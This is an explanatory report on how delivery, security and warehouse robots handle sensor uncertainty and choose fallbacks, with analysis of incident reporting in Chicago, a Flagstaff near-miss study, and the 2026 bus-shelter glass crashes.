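# Field Incidents of Delivery, Security and Warehouse Robots, and How the Robots Handle Uncertainty

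## How a mobile robot decides to go, slow, stop or ask for help

An autonomous mobile robot uses its own sensors and steering to move through a building or street, with no track or onboard driver. Three kinds now work around people in large numbers. Sidewalk delivery robots carry meals and groceries from shops to customers, usually over a mile or two. Security robots patrol malls, campuses and parking garages and send video to guards. Warehouse robots carry shelves, pallets and parcels to the people or machines that pack them. In all these jobs, the sensors give an incomplete picture of what lies ahead, but the robot's software still has to choose an action, even if it is to stand still.

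Sidewalk robots travel at about the pace of a jogger. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, two American operators, told CBS News that their machines cannot exceed 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). The smaller models weigh around 35 kilograms empty. Coco's newest robot also uses roads and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 mph (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). At that speed it has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph.

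Security robots tend to be slower and heavier. The K5, a wheeled patrol robot about as tall as a short adult, weighs 420 pounds and moves at up to 3 mph, according to its maker, Knightscope. Legged robots also do some patrol and inspection work. Boston Dynamics' *Spot* (2020) lists a weight of 32.5 kilograms and a top speed of 1.6 meters per second, or 3.6 mph, for its four-legged robot. Warehouse robots typically move at one to two meters per second on flat indoor floors. They weigh from about a hundred kilograms to well over a tonne with a load, and many work in areas that only trained staff may enter.

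Fleet counts are hard to compare because companies count different things. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia in 2014, has the largest sidewalk fleet. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives a total of more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, up from the 2,700 in Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). In June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would move over 1,200 of them from American university campuses, which its chief executive called "closed, controlled environments", to grocery delivery in cities. Serve Robotics (2026) has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but only 792 made deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, including indoor hospital robots. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Coco's fleet at about 1,000 robots in its profile *Coco*, and Coco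 Robotics (2026) expected to have thousands by the end of the year.

The size of Knightscope's patrol fleet is harder to determine. Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) reports "more than 10,000 Machines & Agents in Network", which includes human guards as well as machines. In August, Knightscope (2026) reported 434 clients in 42 states but did not give a number of robots. Warehouses hold far more robots than sidewalks and patrol routes combined. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025.

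### From a sensor reading to a movement

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a sidewalk toward a black trash bag lying halfway across the path. The robot's software chooses a response in five successive steps, and at each step it can either keep or discard a record of its uncertainty.

The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras record light. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and sonar does the same with sound. Wheel encoders count rotations, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and turning. The K5 carries six lidar and thirteen sonar sensors, and each Coco robot has five cameras. Spot's sensors need light above 2 lux, which is very dim, and reach 4 meters, a distance the robot covers in two and a half seconds at full speed. Black plastic reflects little laser light, so some pulses aimed at the sack will not come back. A missing echo can mean empty space or a dark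 surface. If the software records every missing echo as empty space, its later reasoning cannot account for the uncertainty.

Next the robot builds a map while working out its own position on it, which engineers call simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot* describes how the K5 feeds lidar, sonar, inertial and wheel data into SLAM software because satellite positioning is unreliable indoors and between tall buildings. Coco's robots drive around a new city for roughly a week before launch to record sidewalks, ramps and obstacles, and the fleet then keeps the map current. A stored map helps a robot anticipate fixed obstacles such as poles, but not new ones such as a sack left on the sidewalk that morning.

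An occupancy grid, a common kind of map, divides the ground into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. An unexplored cell starts at 0.5. Suppose each laser beam that passes through a cell indicates a 0.3 chance that the cell is occupied, or odds of 3 to 7. The software combines readings by multiplying their odds. After five such beams, the odds are (3/7)⁵, or about 0.014, and the probability has dropped from 50 percent to 1.4 percent. This method can turn many poor readings into one good estimate, provided their errors are independent. If a single cause spoils all five readings, the software still calculates 1.4 percent, but that estimate is unreliable.

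The third step labels objects, because a dog may move, unlike a bin. A neural network usually does this by scoring every class on a fixed list, with the scores adding up to 1. If the list has no entry for "slumped sack", the network might give 0.45 to "dog", 0.30 to "bin" and the rest to other classes. This spread is a useful sign of doubt, but it is lost if the software passes on only the top label, "dog". Even a score of 0.99 comes from training and is not a measured frequency, so engineers have to check how often labels with that score are right.

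After the robot labels objects and predicts their movements, its planner searches for the path with the lowest total penalty, where a cell's penalty rises with the probability that something occupies it. Many planners simplify this by counting every cell below a threshold as free. With a threshold of 0.2, cells at 0.19 and 0.001 both count as free, and the path may run through either. Designers also have to choose whether the planner treats cells the sensors haven't covered as free, which keeps the robot moving, or as blocked, which makes it halt at every blind corner.

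The last step is the fallback, in which a robot that cannot continue normally slows, stops, retreats or asks for help. Its triggers include a low label score, a path search that finds no route, and a timer that runs out, all of which depend on the earlier steps. In Coco's outline of its system, robots understand their surroundings, anticipate movement, plan routes and execute maneuvers. The outline omits the fallback, perhaps because it was part of a product launch.

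### Recognized uncertainty and confident error

When a well-built robot encounters the sack, it detects that no label scores highly and that the laser and the cameras disagree. This is recognized uncertainty, meaning the robot detects that it cannot identify what is around it. It can then start a fallback, such as creeping forward for a better view, going around, or waiting.

Suppose a warehouse robot with a single laser scanner at ankle height drives toward a table, and the beam passes between the legs. The scanner sweeps the gap many times a second and detects nothing, so the estimated probability of an obstacle falls toward zero, as it did in the grid above. The robot keeps going, and its load hits the tabletop. This is a confident error, in which the robot misreads its surroundings without registering uncertainty, so no fallback starts. A robot can misread a traffic signal in the same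 way. In October 2026 a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on red, and the company attributed the misreading to night lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

The two cases need different fixes. A more cautious threshold makes the robot stop sooner for the sack but does not help with the table, because the estimate there is already far below any threshold an engineer would choose. To protect against confident errors, the robot needs a safeguard that does not fail in the same way, such as a second sensor at another height or a bumper switch. Low speed also helps because it limits the damage whatever the robot has misread. In Donaldson's profile, Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, defends the K5's walking pace on broadly these grounds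 and contrasts it with putting a two-ton driverless car on a public road.

### Kinds of stop and kinds of help

Engineers distinguish protective stops from emergency stops. A protective stop halts the robot automatically when something enters a monitored zone, and the robot can resume afterward. A person triggers an emergency stop, which normally lasts until someone deliberately resets the robot. Boston Dynamics lists collision avoidance and the emergency stop as separate functions on Spot. Collision avoidance automatically keeps a set distance from people and obstacles, while the emergency stop works through the operator's controller. A passer-by who wants Spot to halt therefore has to rely on collision avoidance or find the operator.

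A minimal risk condition, a term from automated road vehicles, is the state, usually stationary, that a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot finish its trip. The idea is central to the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 4, the vehicle handles all the driving within defined conditions and reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. At Level 5, it does the same anywhere a human could drive. Starship claims Level 4 for its robots. Donaldson's profile equates the K5 with Level 5. That is doubtful, because the K5 keeps to smooth surfaces and moderate ramps on sites that engineers spend days preparing. Those are defined conditions, which would make it Level 4 at most.

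Remote operators can help a robot in two ways. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or approves a maneuver while the robot still drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers the robot directly and has to avoid obstacles, which requires a steady video link with very little delay. Remote assistance tolerates a pause because the robot's own collision avoidance keeps running while it waits. Coco built its business on human pilots and presents its 2026 model as the shift from human guidance to full autonomy. Starship says its robots cross roads "without active human supervision", which rules out someone watching each crossing but does not exclude robots calling for assistance when they get stuck.

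### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation shows how these options compete. It is an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. Let p be the chance that the way is not clear, H the harm of going on if it is not, S the cost of stopping here and A the cost of asking. Going on is right only if

p × H < S and p × H < A.

Otherwise the robot should take the cheaper of stopping and asking.

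Suppose p = 0.01 and H = 1,000, so the expected harm of going on is 10. On a wide sidewalk, the robot should stop, because people can walk around it and the harm from stopping is perhaps 1. But stopping on a rail crossing might cause a harm of 500, which makes it the wrong choice even though the sensor uncertainty is the same. A delivery robot did stall on a rail crossing in Miami.

Whether the robot on the tracks should go on or ask depends on how fast the answer comes, because the robot is stopped while it waits. Suppose the 500 covers a stay of 100 seconds, so each second on the tracks adds 5 to A, and the helper's time adds 2. If the answer takes one second, A is 7, which is less than 10, so the robot should ask. If it takes ten seconds, A is 52, and the robot should clear the tracks instead. Asking before it reached the rails would have been better still, because waiting off the tracks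 adds almost nothing to A.

Under the same rule, the largest p at which going on is acceptable is the smaller of S and A, divided by H. This limit is 0.001 on the wide sidewalk and 0.052 on the tracks with a ten-second wait for help. A robot with one fixed threshold for all places will take too much risk in some or be too cautious in others.

Slowing to half speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter, so if harm is proportional to energy, H drops from 1,000 to 250. The robot also needs less distance to stop and collects more readings per meter. If those readings lower p to 0.002, the expected harm is 0.5, and creeping forward is better than even a stop with a penalty of 1. If they raise p instead, the robot learns this while it is still moving slowly.

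### How the choice goes wrong

A robot that follows the rule will still act badly if one of the numbers is wrong. In a confident error, the wrong number is p, the estimated chance of an obstacle. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 but the software's estimate is 0.0005. The robot proceeds because the estimated harm is only 0.5, while the real expected harm is 300. Even very rare errors of this kind can matter for a large fleet. Starship's robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day, so one misreading per million crossings would mean one about every eight days. The estimate can also become unreliable when the setting changes, which is a reason to watch how robots with a long record on campuses perform on city streets.

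Companies usually get S wrong by assuming that a stopped robot is safe. That assumption is reasonable in a fenced warehouse aisle, but not on tracks, at curb ramps or in the middle of a road. A stop that only delays a delivery for the operator may force someone in a wheelchair into traffic to get past. CBS News reported that obstruction was the biggest theme in the complaints a Chicago petitioner gathered, which included robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. These complaints show that stops can burden people outside the company, and a company that sets S from its own delivery times will leave that burden out. They can't show how often this happens, because a petition attracts people who are already annoyed.

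The cost of asking for help is probably the easiest of these numbers to underestimate, because it looks low on an ordinary day. Part of it is wages. Sacra's *Fleet-updated urban delivery map* reports that remote operators' interventions kill profit margins in dense cities, which gives companies a reason to have their robots ask less. Staffing is also thin. A Coco announcement in Plant Automation Technology's *Coco Robotics Brings Autonomous Delivery* lists about one full-time operations job for every ten robots. Those jobs include maintenance, charging and field support, so the number of people free to answer a robot at a given moment must be well below one for every ten.

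Requests for help can quickly exceed what a helper can handle. In an example that again uses invented figures, each robot asks for help twice an hour and each request takes a minute, so one helper can serve 30 robots with no time to spare. If a snowfall or street closure raises the rate to six requests an hour per robot, the same 30 robots create three hours of work every hour. The queue then grows for as long as the disruption lasts, and the robots in it stand still while they wait.

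A request for help also has to reach the helper. Donaldson recounts that Knightscope's engineers first assumed cellular networks would always be available, then ran into unexpected outages even in large cities. Coco's new robot computes on board and does not need the cloud to drive, but it still needs a network to ask a person for help. A storm can blur the cameras, bury the sidewalk and cut the connection at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several safeguards at once. A robot whose last fallback is to ask for help will then wait wherever it stopped, at whatever S applies there.

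## Who records robot incidents: Chicago's reports and an Arizona near-miss study

It is hard to establish how often robots choose badly, because the companies hold the fullest logs and publish little from them. Cities, campaigners, researchers and online databases also record some incidents, but each records different kinds. Chicago is a useful place to compare these records because two companies, the city government and a residents' petition have all collected reports of incidents on the same sidewalks.

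### What Chicago requires and what it has published

Chicago's city council approved a delivery robot pilot in 2022. Coco received its license in November 2024, and Serve started in September 2025. The city's departments of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection (BACP) and Transportation (CDOT) run the pilot, which will end in May 2027 unless the council acts. BACP told CBS News that the permit terms require the companies to report injuries related to the robots. CDOT said both departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026).

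Journalists are the main source for what those reports contain. A Chicago Tribune article, republished as Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, put the companies' 2025 total at "just a handful" of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles, without an exact number. In one incident, a man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. In July, someone recovered a Coco robot from a canal. City records also list three Serve robots as "flipped" in December, apparently by people. Two were standing still and the third was delivering a meal.

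A robot in a canal is not an injury, so either the permit terms cover more than BACP's summary does or the companies report some events voluntarily. After the trip, a Serve representative said that the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. If companies must report only injuries, whether the city hears about an event can depend on the company's first impression of the person.

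CBS News interviewed Anthony Jonas, a resident who collided with a robot near his apartment, hit his eyelid on its flag and also needed stitches. He may be the man who was running for the bus, or Chicago may have had two such injuries that fall. Outsiders can't tell which, because there is no public list of incidents.

The city has been slow to publish its own findings. In 2022 an official expected a mid-pilot assessment that would include complaints and feedback, Smart Cities Dive reported. In December 2025 BACP still described the assessment as under way, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. In March 2026 petitioners were still asking for safety and accessibility data.

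That December the city also added a robot category to 311, its service for non-emergency requests. Residents can use it to submit safety issues and complaints, according to Popular Science. Chicago publishes its 311 records as open data in *311 Service Requests*, so it should be possible to count the robot complaints. No total has appeared in coverage of the pilot. A total would include only complaints from people who knew about the category and used it.

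### A handful of incidents or several hundred

In the fall of 2025, Chicago resident Josh Robertson started a petition to pause the pilot. By December 8, more than 2,350 people had signed it and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios. By mid-February, the petition page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), listed more than 3,600 signatures and over 900 people who had used its incident field. Reports had more than doubled while signatures rose by about half. Snow, more robots, or the front-page newspaper story about the petition could explain the difference, but the totals alone can't separate these causes.

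The 350 reports and the 30,000 miles don't describe the same events, so dividing them to get one report every 86 miles doesn't produce a meaningful incident rate. Residents could use the petition's field to report anything that bothered them. In The Independent's *Chicago residents are rushing to sign petition to ban delivery robots*, Robertson described reports of obstruction and of collisions with people, pets and bicycles. Other reports mentioned robots getting in the way of emergency vehicles, and some expressed worries about surveillance, which may involve no incident. Several people can report the same blocked crosswalk, or it can go unreported. The form also has no mileage data and no company video to check claims against.

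The companies' count has the opposite weakness because it includes only events that staff noticed or were told about and then classed as reportable. A wheelchair user who has to turn back at a blocked ramp may not contact anyone. Neither count measures how often robots obstruct people, though each can be accurate by its own rules.

On August 31, 2026, a woman on a morning run filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco attributed the crowding to a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports that the video went viral and that residents complained about robot traffic jams. Coverage mentioned no injury, so a rule that required reports only of injuries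 would not have captured the blockage, which became public through the woman's video.

### How much a handful can show

If the handful was five incidents, the rate was 1.7 per 10,000 miles, but chance has a large effect on such a small count. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, and the usual 95 percent range for the average is 1.6 to 11.7 incidents per 30,000 miles. Five or more incidents would occur only 2.5 percent of the time at the low end of that range, as would five or fewer at the high end. The range is roughly 0.5 to 3.9 per 10,000 miles, so the high end is about seven times the low end.

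The rate also depends on what counts as an incident. The trip, the canal and the three flipped robots make five incidents if each flipped robot counts separately, or three if all the flipping counts as one. Three incidents would give a rate of 1.0, with a range of 0.2 to 2.9. For injuries to people, only the trip counts among these examples. One injury gives a rate of 0.3, but the range of 0.01 to 1.9 is so wide that the estimate is of little use.

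Numbers like these can't show whether the robots are improving either. If the companies drove another 30,000 miles the next year and reported two incidents instead of five, that would look like a 60 percent drop. But even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, a total of seven incidents over the two years would include two or fewer in the second year about 23 percent of the time.

All these ranges account only for chance, not for incidents the companies never heard about, which may be the bigger error. They also assume that incidents are independent, but one group of vandals can flip three robots in a night. The mileage combines two quite different operations, so a pooled rate may not describe either one. According to WBEZ Chicago, a human always monitors Coco's robots remotely, while Serve's mostly drive themselves and people step in when necessary.

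### Filming near misses on an Arizona campus

A camera on a pole records an encounter whether or not anyone would report it. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) used such cameras for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, a study at Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff, where Starship had been delivering food since March 2019. They were looking for near misses, in which a collision almost happens. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a few days of video can capture enough of them to analyze. A federal transportation grant paid for the work.

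The team chose ten busy sites and mounted cameras about ten feet above the ground. They recorded from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on five days in early fall 2021, in clear weather, and reviewed 187 hours from around mealtimes and class changes. Two researchers watched every 15-minute clip in which a robot appeared. When the paths of a robot and a person crossed within about five seconds, they marked the patch of ground where the paths met. They noted when the first of the two left it (t₁) and when the second reached it (t₂). The gap is the post-encroachment time, or PET:

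PET = t₂ − t₁

If a robot leaves a spot and a student steps on it 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. When the two researchers' values differed by less than a second, they kept the lower one, which makes the encounters look slightly more severe. They settled larger differences by watching the clip again. They also removed encounters that people had started on purpose.

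A PET of 1.5 seconds or less counted as a dangerous conflict, one above 1.5 and up to 3 seconds as a moderate conflict, and one above 3 and up to 5 seconds as a normal interaction. Gehrke and colleagues call the choice of thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary" and justify it partly by citing an earlier study of cyclists and turning vehicles in Montreal. But a car at 30 mph covers 20 meters in 1.5 seconds, while a robot at 4 mph covers only 2.7 meters. People often walk that close behind one another, so "dangerous" is a strong word for many of these encounters.

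The researchers found 201 encounters, of which 169 involved pedestrians, 23 cyclists and 9 other people, such as scooter riders. The table covers the pedestrians and cyclists.

| Severity | PET | Encounters | Robot reached the spot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.5 seconds or less | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Moderate | Over 1.5, up to 3 seconds | 66 | 45 (68%) |
| Normal | Over 3, up to 5 seconds | 86 | 34 (40%) |

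In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young report 40 dangerous and 60 moderate cases and say the robots were mostly to blame. The moderate total is actually 66, and the study did not measure blame. Gehrke and colleagues recorded who reached the shared spot first (the robot, in 57 percent of encounters) and treated that party as having initiated the conflict.

Still, the robot arrived first in a larger share of the more serious conflicts. In the researchers' statistical model, which also accounts for direction of travel and swerving, the odds of a more serious category were nearly six times as high when the robot arrived first. The 95 percent range is wide, from about 3 to 13 times. The robots probably cause some of this difference, since a robot that cuts across a walker's path creates a conflict, and the researchers recommend routes with fewer busy crossings.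 But the difference may also arise partly because the person controls the gap when the robot goes first, and someone used to the robots may be content to pass just behind one. When the robot arrives second, its collision avoidance determines how close it gets.

In 28 dangerous conflicts, the robot reached the point where their paths crossed before the pedestrian did, and half of those pedestrians took no evasive action. They may not have noticed the robot, or they may have seen that it was already moving aside or would miss them. In the ten dangerous conflicts where the pedestrian arrived first, every pedestrian swerved.

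Twelve encounters, all with pedestrians, had a PET of zero. In presenting the video results, the researchers explain that a zero meant either a crash or a moment when part of a person's body was directly above the robot, which is less than two feet tall. There could have been anywhere from none to twelve collisions. *Got robot delivery?*, a Northern Arizona University news release, describes these encounters as collisions.

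The tables also show how the robots responded when nothing went wrong, which incident reports almost never record. Across the 201 encounters, there were roughly 72 complete stops. Pedestrians made only three of them and cyclists none. Even if all nine people who were neither pedestrians nor cyclists stopped, robots made about 60 of the stops. People mostly swerved or carried on. A remark in the text that robots tended to swerve in the more serious conflicts does not fit these figures. The video can't show whether a robot stopped because it was uncertain or because it had correctly predicted someone's path and was giving way.

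Path layout seems to have mattered more than crowd size. One site had a path over 19 feet wide, no intersecting paths and about 209 pedestrians per quarter hour, and no encounters occurred there. Another site had almost the same robot traffic and half as many pedestrians, but its path was 11 feet wide and crossed two others. There were 23 encounters with pedestrians there, five of them dangerous.

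These figures can't be applied to Chicago. On average, about four robots passed through the filmed areas every quarter hour, which implies something like 3,000 passages in 187 hours and one dangerous conflict per 75 passages. If each passage covered around 100 feet, a guess based on the size of the areas, the robots drove less than 60 miles on camera. The rate would then be about 0.7 dangerous conflicts per mile, thousands of times the rate of incidents that companies reported in Chicago. Most of that difference must come from the definitions and from filming busy places at busy hours.

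The study is also limited to one company's robots on one campus, in daylight and dry weather, among people who had lived with them for over two years. Gehrke and colleagues warn that a campus does not represent a city's streets or general population. They had no comparison with ordinary encounters between pedestrians, so the video can't show how much risk the robots added.

A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2023 as *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*. Tan and Guan calibrated a city planning model to 201 observed interactions, apparently the ones from this study's five days in Flagstaff. They used the model to test more than 5,250 scenarios with different sidewalk widths and traffic levels, all of which depend on those five days of data.

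### Which cases reach the databases

Incident databases rely on published accounts, so an event usually has to make the news before it is recorded. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* says the collection represents "public incidents", because American aviation law requires reports of accidents but no such requirement covers AI systems in general. The first researchers started with an existing set of links, then searched Google and opened promising results from the first three pages. They left out cases that were hypothetical or caused no real harm.

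The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor keeps between 10 and 30 of about 1,000 events a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of all cases.

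The two databases count incidents differently. For the Chicago bus shelter crashes of March 2026, the AI Incident Database has one entry per crash. The entry for Coco's, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026), cites one press article, and an editor created it more than three months after the event. The OECD monitor also has two entries, but OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) combines both crashes, and OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) covers Chicago again and adds Valence. Such overlap is not surprising, because the monitor's software groups events by comparing summaries, and late articles are likely to start a new entry. The second entry also attributes the crashes to failures in the robots' navigation systems, though the companies were still investigating at the time.

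The Machine Record covers only commercial physical robots. It lists the sources for each case, grades them by tier, and offers to publish companies' replies unedited. That makes an entry easier to check, but the evidence is often the same press coverage. For the Tallinn red-light collision, it cites four online articles and notes that it has not yet linked any regulator or court document. It puts a post on the blogging site note.com in the same tier as a report from Estonia's public broadcaster.

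These methods overrepresent confident errors. People film a robot that breaks a pane of glass, but reporters have little reason to write about one that recognizes its uncertainty, waits ten seconds and drives on, or one that requests remote help and gets it in time. The databases can therefore show how robots fail, but not how often a fallback worked. They also lack miles traveled, so a company with more entries may simply have more robots on the street. A separate system of workplace records covers warehouse injuries.

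The companies could supply much of this missing information. Coco's cameras record constantly, and Coco and Serve told CBS News that they review video when someone reports a safety issue. Their monthly reports to Chicago could include miles driven, stops longer than a set time and requests for help, and the city could publish the totals without releasing any footage.

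## Two delivery robots that broke bus shelter glass in Chicago, 2026

In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, two days apart. Neither crash injured anyone. A security camera filmed the Serve crash. Serve later blamed its sensors, and Coco blamed dull light and a remote operator's decision.

### Dates, times and footage

The Serve robot, named Nasir, hit a shelter at Grand and Racine avenues in West Town on Sunday, March 22. According to Government Technology, Bayard Elfvin, whose construction firm has offices there, supplied the security footage and said the crash happened on Sunday morning. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) also gives March 22. Popular Science gives Monday, March 23, perhaps because a post from that day made the aftermath widely known. Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town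 bus shelter glass* (2026) reproduces the post, which had 3.6 million views by Tuesday afternoon.

Coco's robot hit a bus shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street in Old Town on Tuesday, March 24. *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (Jordan, 2026) dates the crash to Monday, but Coco confirmed that it happened on Tuesday.

The times of day are less certain. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article that a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory reposted, puts the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and the Coco crash at about 8:30 a.m. This contradicts both Elfvin and the local news site Block Club Chicago, which the AI Incident Database quotes as putting the Coco crash at about 4 p.m. The article probably swapped the two times. It describes cloudy weather at both crashes, but that detail is also unreliable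 if the reporter looked up the weather for the wrong hours. The sun was well up at both times, so Coco's phrase "muted lighting" refers to cloud rather than dusk.

Several videos together show most of what the Serve robot did. Popular Science describes it driving almost halfway past the shelter, then suddenly veering into the glass. In the security footage, it stays put after the pane shatters, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026). A few moments later, it backs up several feet. FOX 5 DC's *Viral videos show Chicago delivery robots after shattering glass* describes it moving back and forth through the debris before stopping again. It isn't clear whether the robot's software or a remote supervisor controlled those movements.

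Less evidence is available about the Coco crash. Video from the scene shows a stationary robot beside a pile of glass, and Popular Science relays a report that it swerved into the shelter during a delivery. The city's joint statement confirmed that both robots had hit shelter glass and made the companies responsible for the repair costs, but it gave no cause, so the only explanations come from the companies.

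### A confident error and an operator's decision

Serve first called such incidents "extremely rare" and told CBS News, in *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Serve evidently did not count an incident the previous fall in which a man needed stitches after tripping over one of its robots. By mid-April, Serve had traced the crash to all three sensor systems missing the glass wall at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026).

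If every sensor returned the same readings it would for open air, the robot made a confident error: its map showed a clear path, and nothing triggered a fallback. The footage is consistent with this, since no description of it mentions the robot slowing before impact. The robot also would not have requested help. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, says remote supervisors assist when robots cannot navigate certain conditions, but a robot with a clear path on its map would not have detected a problem.

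It is unclear from Serve's word "missed" whether the sensors recorded any trace of the pane. If they recorded none, the robot needs a different kind of sensor. If they recorded a faint trace that the software discarded as noise, a software change could help the robot recognize its uncertainty in a similar case instead of repeating the error. Serve announced changes to both its software and its next hardware, so the announcement doesn't show which of these happened.

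Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, told the reporter whose article GRASP Lab reposted that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". He said that dull light had made the glass difficult to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. By this account, the operator went ahead despite good reason to hold back. The sensor picture was poor, and anyone who recognizes a bus shelter knows that there is usually glass between the posts.

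Still, Hansen did not say that the robot detected any uncertainty. Perhaps it stopped and requested help, and the operator gave a bad answer. Or the operator may already have been steering, seen what looked like an empty gap on the screen, and confidently made the wrong decision. Coco later told operators never to go through shelters "regardless of perceived visibility", which makes the second possibility plausible, because an operator who relies on the robot's cameras can miss whatever the cameras fail to show clearly.

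The robot's collision avoidance did not prevent the impact either. Unless the operator had switched it off, Coco's sensors also failed to detect the glass in time, even if every component worked as designed. The two companies' accounts may therefore differ less than they seem to. Coco also had a commercial reason to prefer operator error as the explanation, because it was presenting its newest robot as fully autonomous. It separately denied that geolocation was the cause, after people online blamed a positioning system it had begun to adopt less than two weeks earlier.

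### Why lasers and cameras miss clean glass

Most of a laser beam that hits a clean pane of glass passes through. About 8 percent reflects, and because glass is smooth, it reflects as it would from a mirror and returns to the sensor only if the beam hit nearly head-on. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the results as missed detections and ghost points, which are false obstacles that reflections create.

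A sensor that misses a glass pane can still return a distance to whatever is behind it. In the bench tests of *Experimental review of distance sensors for indoor mapping* (2021), a Hokuyo laser scanner detected clear glass at 20 centimeters or more and a Kinect depth camera at 50 centimeters or more, but an RPLidar scanner did not detect it at any distance tried. The RPLidar's average error in measuring a metal plate 2 meters away was 88 millimeters through glass and 149 millimeters without it. The reading through the pane looked like any other, so the software had no basis for flagging it as unreliable. An occupancy grid would treat a hundred such readings as independent evidence of open space, although they all result from the same failure to detect the glass.

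Cameras also have trouble with the pane, but for a different reason. A stereo pair measures distance by matching surface details between two images, and clear glass has no texture to match, as the robotics engineer Ashish Deelip Ghatge explained in The Food Institute's *Watch Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters*. The cameras mostly record the scene behind the glass, or a reflection. A neural network can learn to recognize glass from its frame and glints, but this recognition depends on the light.

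Dirt makes glass easier for both kinds of sensor to detect. Dust and dried salt scatter light in all directions, so some of a laser pulse comes back even from a slanted pane, and the specks give a stereo camera something to match between its two images. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, said that shelters collect dirt and snow over the winter and that a rainstorm can make the glass transparent again. He was "willing to bet" that changing illumination and reflections played a part in the crashes. This was an expert's guess, made without the robots' data, though newly washed panes would be expected in late March.

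Dull light can't fully explain a crash by a robot with lidar, which supplies its own light. Clouds may have removed the glints that would have let the cameras detect the glass, but lidar would have had trouble with clean glass on a bright day too.

Kumar compared the crashes to the "edge cases" of self-driving cars, events that developers have not yet modeled. That description fits the particular mix of light and clean glass better than glass itself. Guo and colleagues cite research from 2008 on laser scanners failing at mirrors and windows, and a company that runs robots on city sidewalks can expect them to encounter bus shelters.

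### Detecting glass with sound

A glass pane that lets most light through still reflects nearly all the sound that reaches it from the air, because glass is much denser and stiffer than air. An ultrasonic sensor therefore measures the distance to the pane itself. *Saranga* (2026) uses ultrasonic sensing on palm-sized drones and tests them around walls of transparent plastic film less than 0.02 millimeters thick.

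Hopkins, Murali, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built the Penn system, which they describe in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*. They fitted a 280-gram drone with an infrared depth camera and an ultrasonic sensor that measures a single distance, up to 5 meters. When the camera faces a pane almost squarely, a little infrared light bounces straight back and makes a small bright speckle in the depth image, surrounded by empty space. The speckle gives the pane's true distance.

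The software first discards everything well beyond the distance the ultrasonic sensor measured, which removes objects behind the glass. It then searches for round, isolated speckles that persist over several frames. Finally, it fills the empty region around each speckle with the speckle's depth, so the pane appears in the map as a solid surface.

In the results below, precision is the share of detections that were really glass, and recall is the share of the glass that the system detected. Recall matters more for avoiding a crash.

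| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pane, head-on | 92.3% | 96% |
| Clear pane, 5-degree angle | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Objects behind pane, head-on | 92.1% | 79.6% |
| Same, without ultrasound | 80.2% | 65.7% |
| Objects behind pane, 5-degree angle | 100% | 41.3% |
| Same, without ultrasound | 100% | 41.3% |
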